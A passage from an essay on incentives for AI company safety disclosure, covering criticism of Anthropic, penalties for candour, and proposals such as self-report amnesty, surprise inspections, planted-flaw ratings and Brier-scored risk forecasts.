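The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", published on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the center later reported more than 1,000 signatures in its newsletter. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments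 to pause.

The campaigners attacked Anthropic for a gap between its words and its conduct, not for admitting too much. That is a legitimate criticism, but they could see the gap only because Anthropic had published both the warnings and the commitments. A rival that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise. If campaigners mainly punish inconsistency, companies can avoid criticism by behaving better or, more easily, by promising less.

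Soon afterwards, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken the costly step of delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism contributed. They can see the delay but not the work staff do during it, which is what could make the model safer.

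Investors did not visibly punish candour. Anthropic told them that its models had broken into real systems and that AI might threaten humanity, and 24 days later it completed the largest share offering on record. The warnings may have lowered the price, but not by enough to stop the offering.

Companies that disclosed little drew criticism when outsiders noticed a missing document. Sixty British parliamentarians publicly complained about Google's slow reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and researchers at rival companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which it published the following month. Outsiders don't notice a missing incident report, because they don't know there was anything to report. In early 2023 a hacker stole details from OpenAI's internal discussions. The company told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of the theft only when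 *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

Outsiders penalise a company for failing to publish a system card, and sometimes for revealing an incident. Both pressures favour a company with complete documents and no bad news. There is much less evidence than in accounting that candour leads to real losses, such as fines or departing customers. Rice and colleagues had hundreds of companies to compare. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins of this kind, and there is no group of companies known to have hidden one to compare them with.

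### Rewarding companies for finding problems

Outsiders could change what they reward. In the effort model, suppose they pay $\gamma$ for each unit of substance as well as $\beta$ for each unit of artifact. Then

$$s = \frac{m+\gamma-k\beta}{1-k^2}$$

With $m=1$, $k=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, a reward of $\gamma=0.25$ is enough to raise $s$ from 0.67 back to 1, its level without outside pressure. The reward for substance can therefore offset a much larger reward for documents. The hard part is finding something observable to reward, and most proposals would reward the discovery of problems.

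US aviation has protected self-reports since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protection would lower an AI company's cost of disclosing the problems it finds. Suppose searching old transcripts costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem, fixing that problem early saves $10 million, and disclosing it costs $12 million. The company would lose $1.4 million on average by searching. If protection cut the cost of disclosure to $3 million, the company would gain $0.4 million on average.

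The strongest objection is that an amnesty lets a careless company escape the consequences by confessing. Lawmakers could limit this by waiving only regulators' fines, so that victims could still sue, and by excluding repeated or deliberate violations. But companies may fear lawsuits most, so allowing them would also weaken the incentive to confess. SB 53 already offers a small part of this protection by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

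A rating could give points for serious problems that a company found itself, published and fixed. Investors in the Sarbanes-Oxley studies rewarded such repairs. But a company with a worse model has more flaws to find, and a company that wants points could deliberately leave easy flaws in place to find later. Raters could instead plant flaws and score the share that the company's reviewers catch, which doesn't rise when the model gets worse. That score would measure how well reviewers find the kinds of flaw that raters can think of.

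**Unannounced checks.** Suppose a company leaves a safeguard switched off for 30 days in a year. If inspectors turn up on 12 random days, the chance that at least one visit falls within the lapse is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{30}{365}\right)^{12} \approx 0.64$$

An auditor who visits once, on a date the company knows, would miss a disabled safeguard if staff switched it back on first. Auditors who work permanently inside the company could check more often. A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators.

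Surprise inspections work well for things an inspector can verify on the spot, such as whether a test machine can reach the internet. They help much less with the most important questions, such as how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, because the inspector will get the same uncertain answer whether or not the visit was announced. Inspectors with broad access are also a security risk, and those who stay for years may come to share the company's views.

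Raters could ask companies to attach probabilities to their safety claims and check them later. A common scoring method is the Brier score, $(q-x)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately believes there is a 20% chance of a serious jailbreak within six months. If it says 20%, its expected score is 0.16. If it says 2%, its expected score is about 0.19. A company gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, so one that knows little does better to admit it than to sound sure.

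But the difference between 0.16 and 0.19 is small, and a company might accept the worse score to get a headline about a 2% risk. It would take many forecasts to show that the company habitually understates risk. For catastrophes the method fails, because a company that says 0.1% when the truth is 5% will almost always get an excellent score. Scoring is still worth doing for jailbreaks, cheating and break-ins, where the results arrive within months. Raters would have to choose the questions themselves, or companies would forecast only what they were sure of.

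Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a shared standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common tests and a common definition of an incident would let outsiders compare companies, which they can hardly do now. If all members had to search their transcripts in the same way, a company would no longer look worse than the others because it had searched harder and found more incidents.

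Nuclear power offers a good precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect plants and grade them confidentially. The grades affect operators' insurance premiums. The institute has a strong reputation, partly because every operator knows that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry.

The obvious objection is that companies will write standards they already meet. American auditors largely did this until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The nuclear institute works alongside a government regulator that can shut a plant down, but the planned AI body would have no comparable regulator. The AI body's members also compete fiercely, so each has a reason to resist any standard that would delay its next model.
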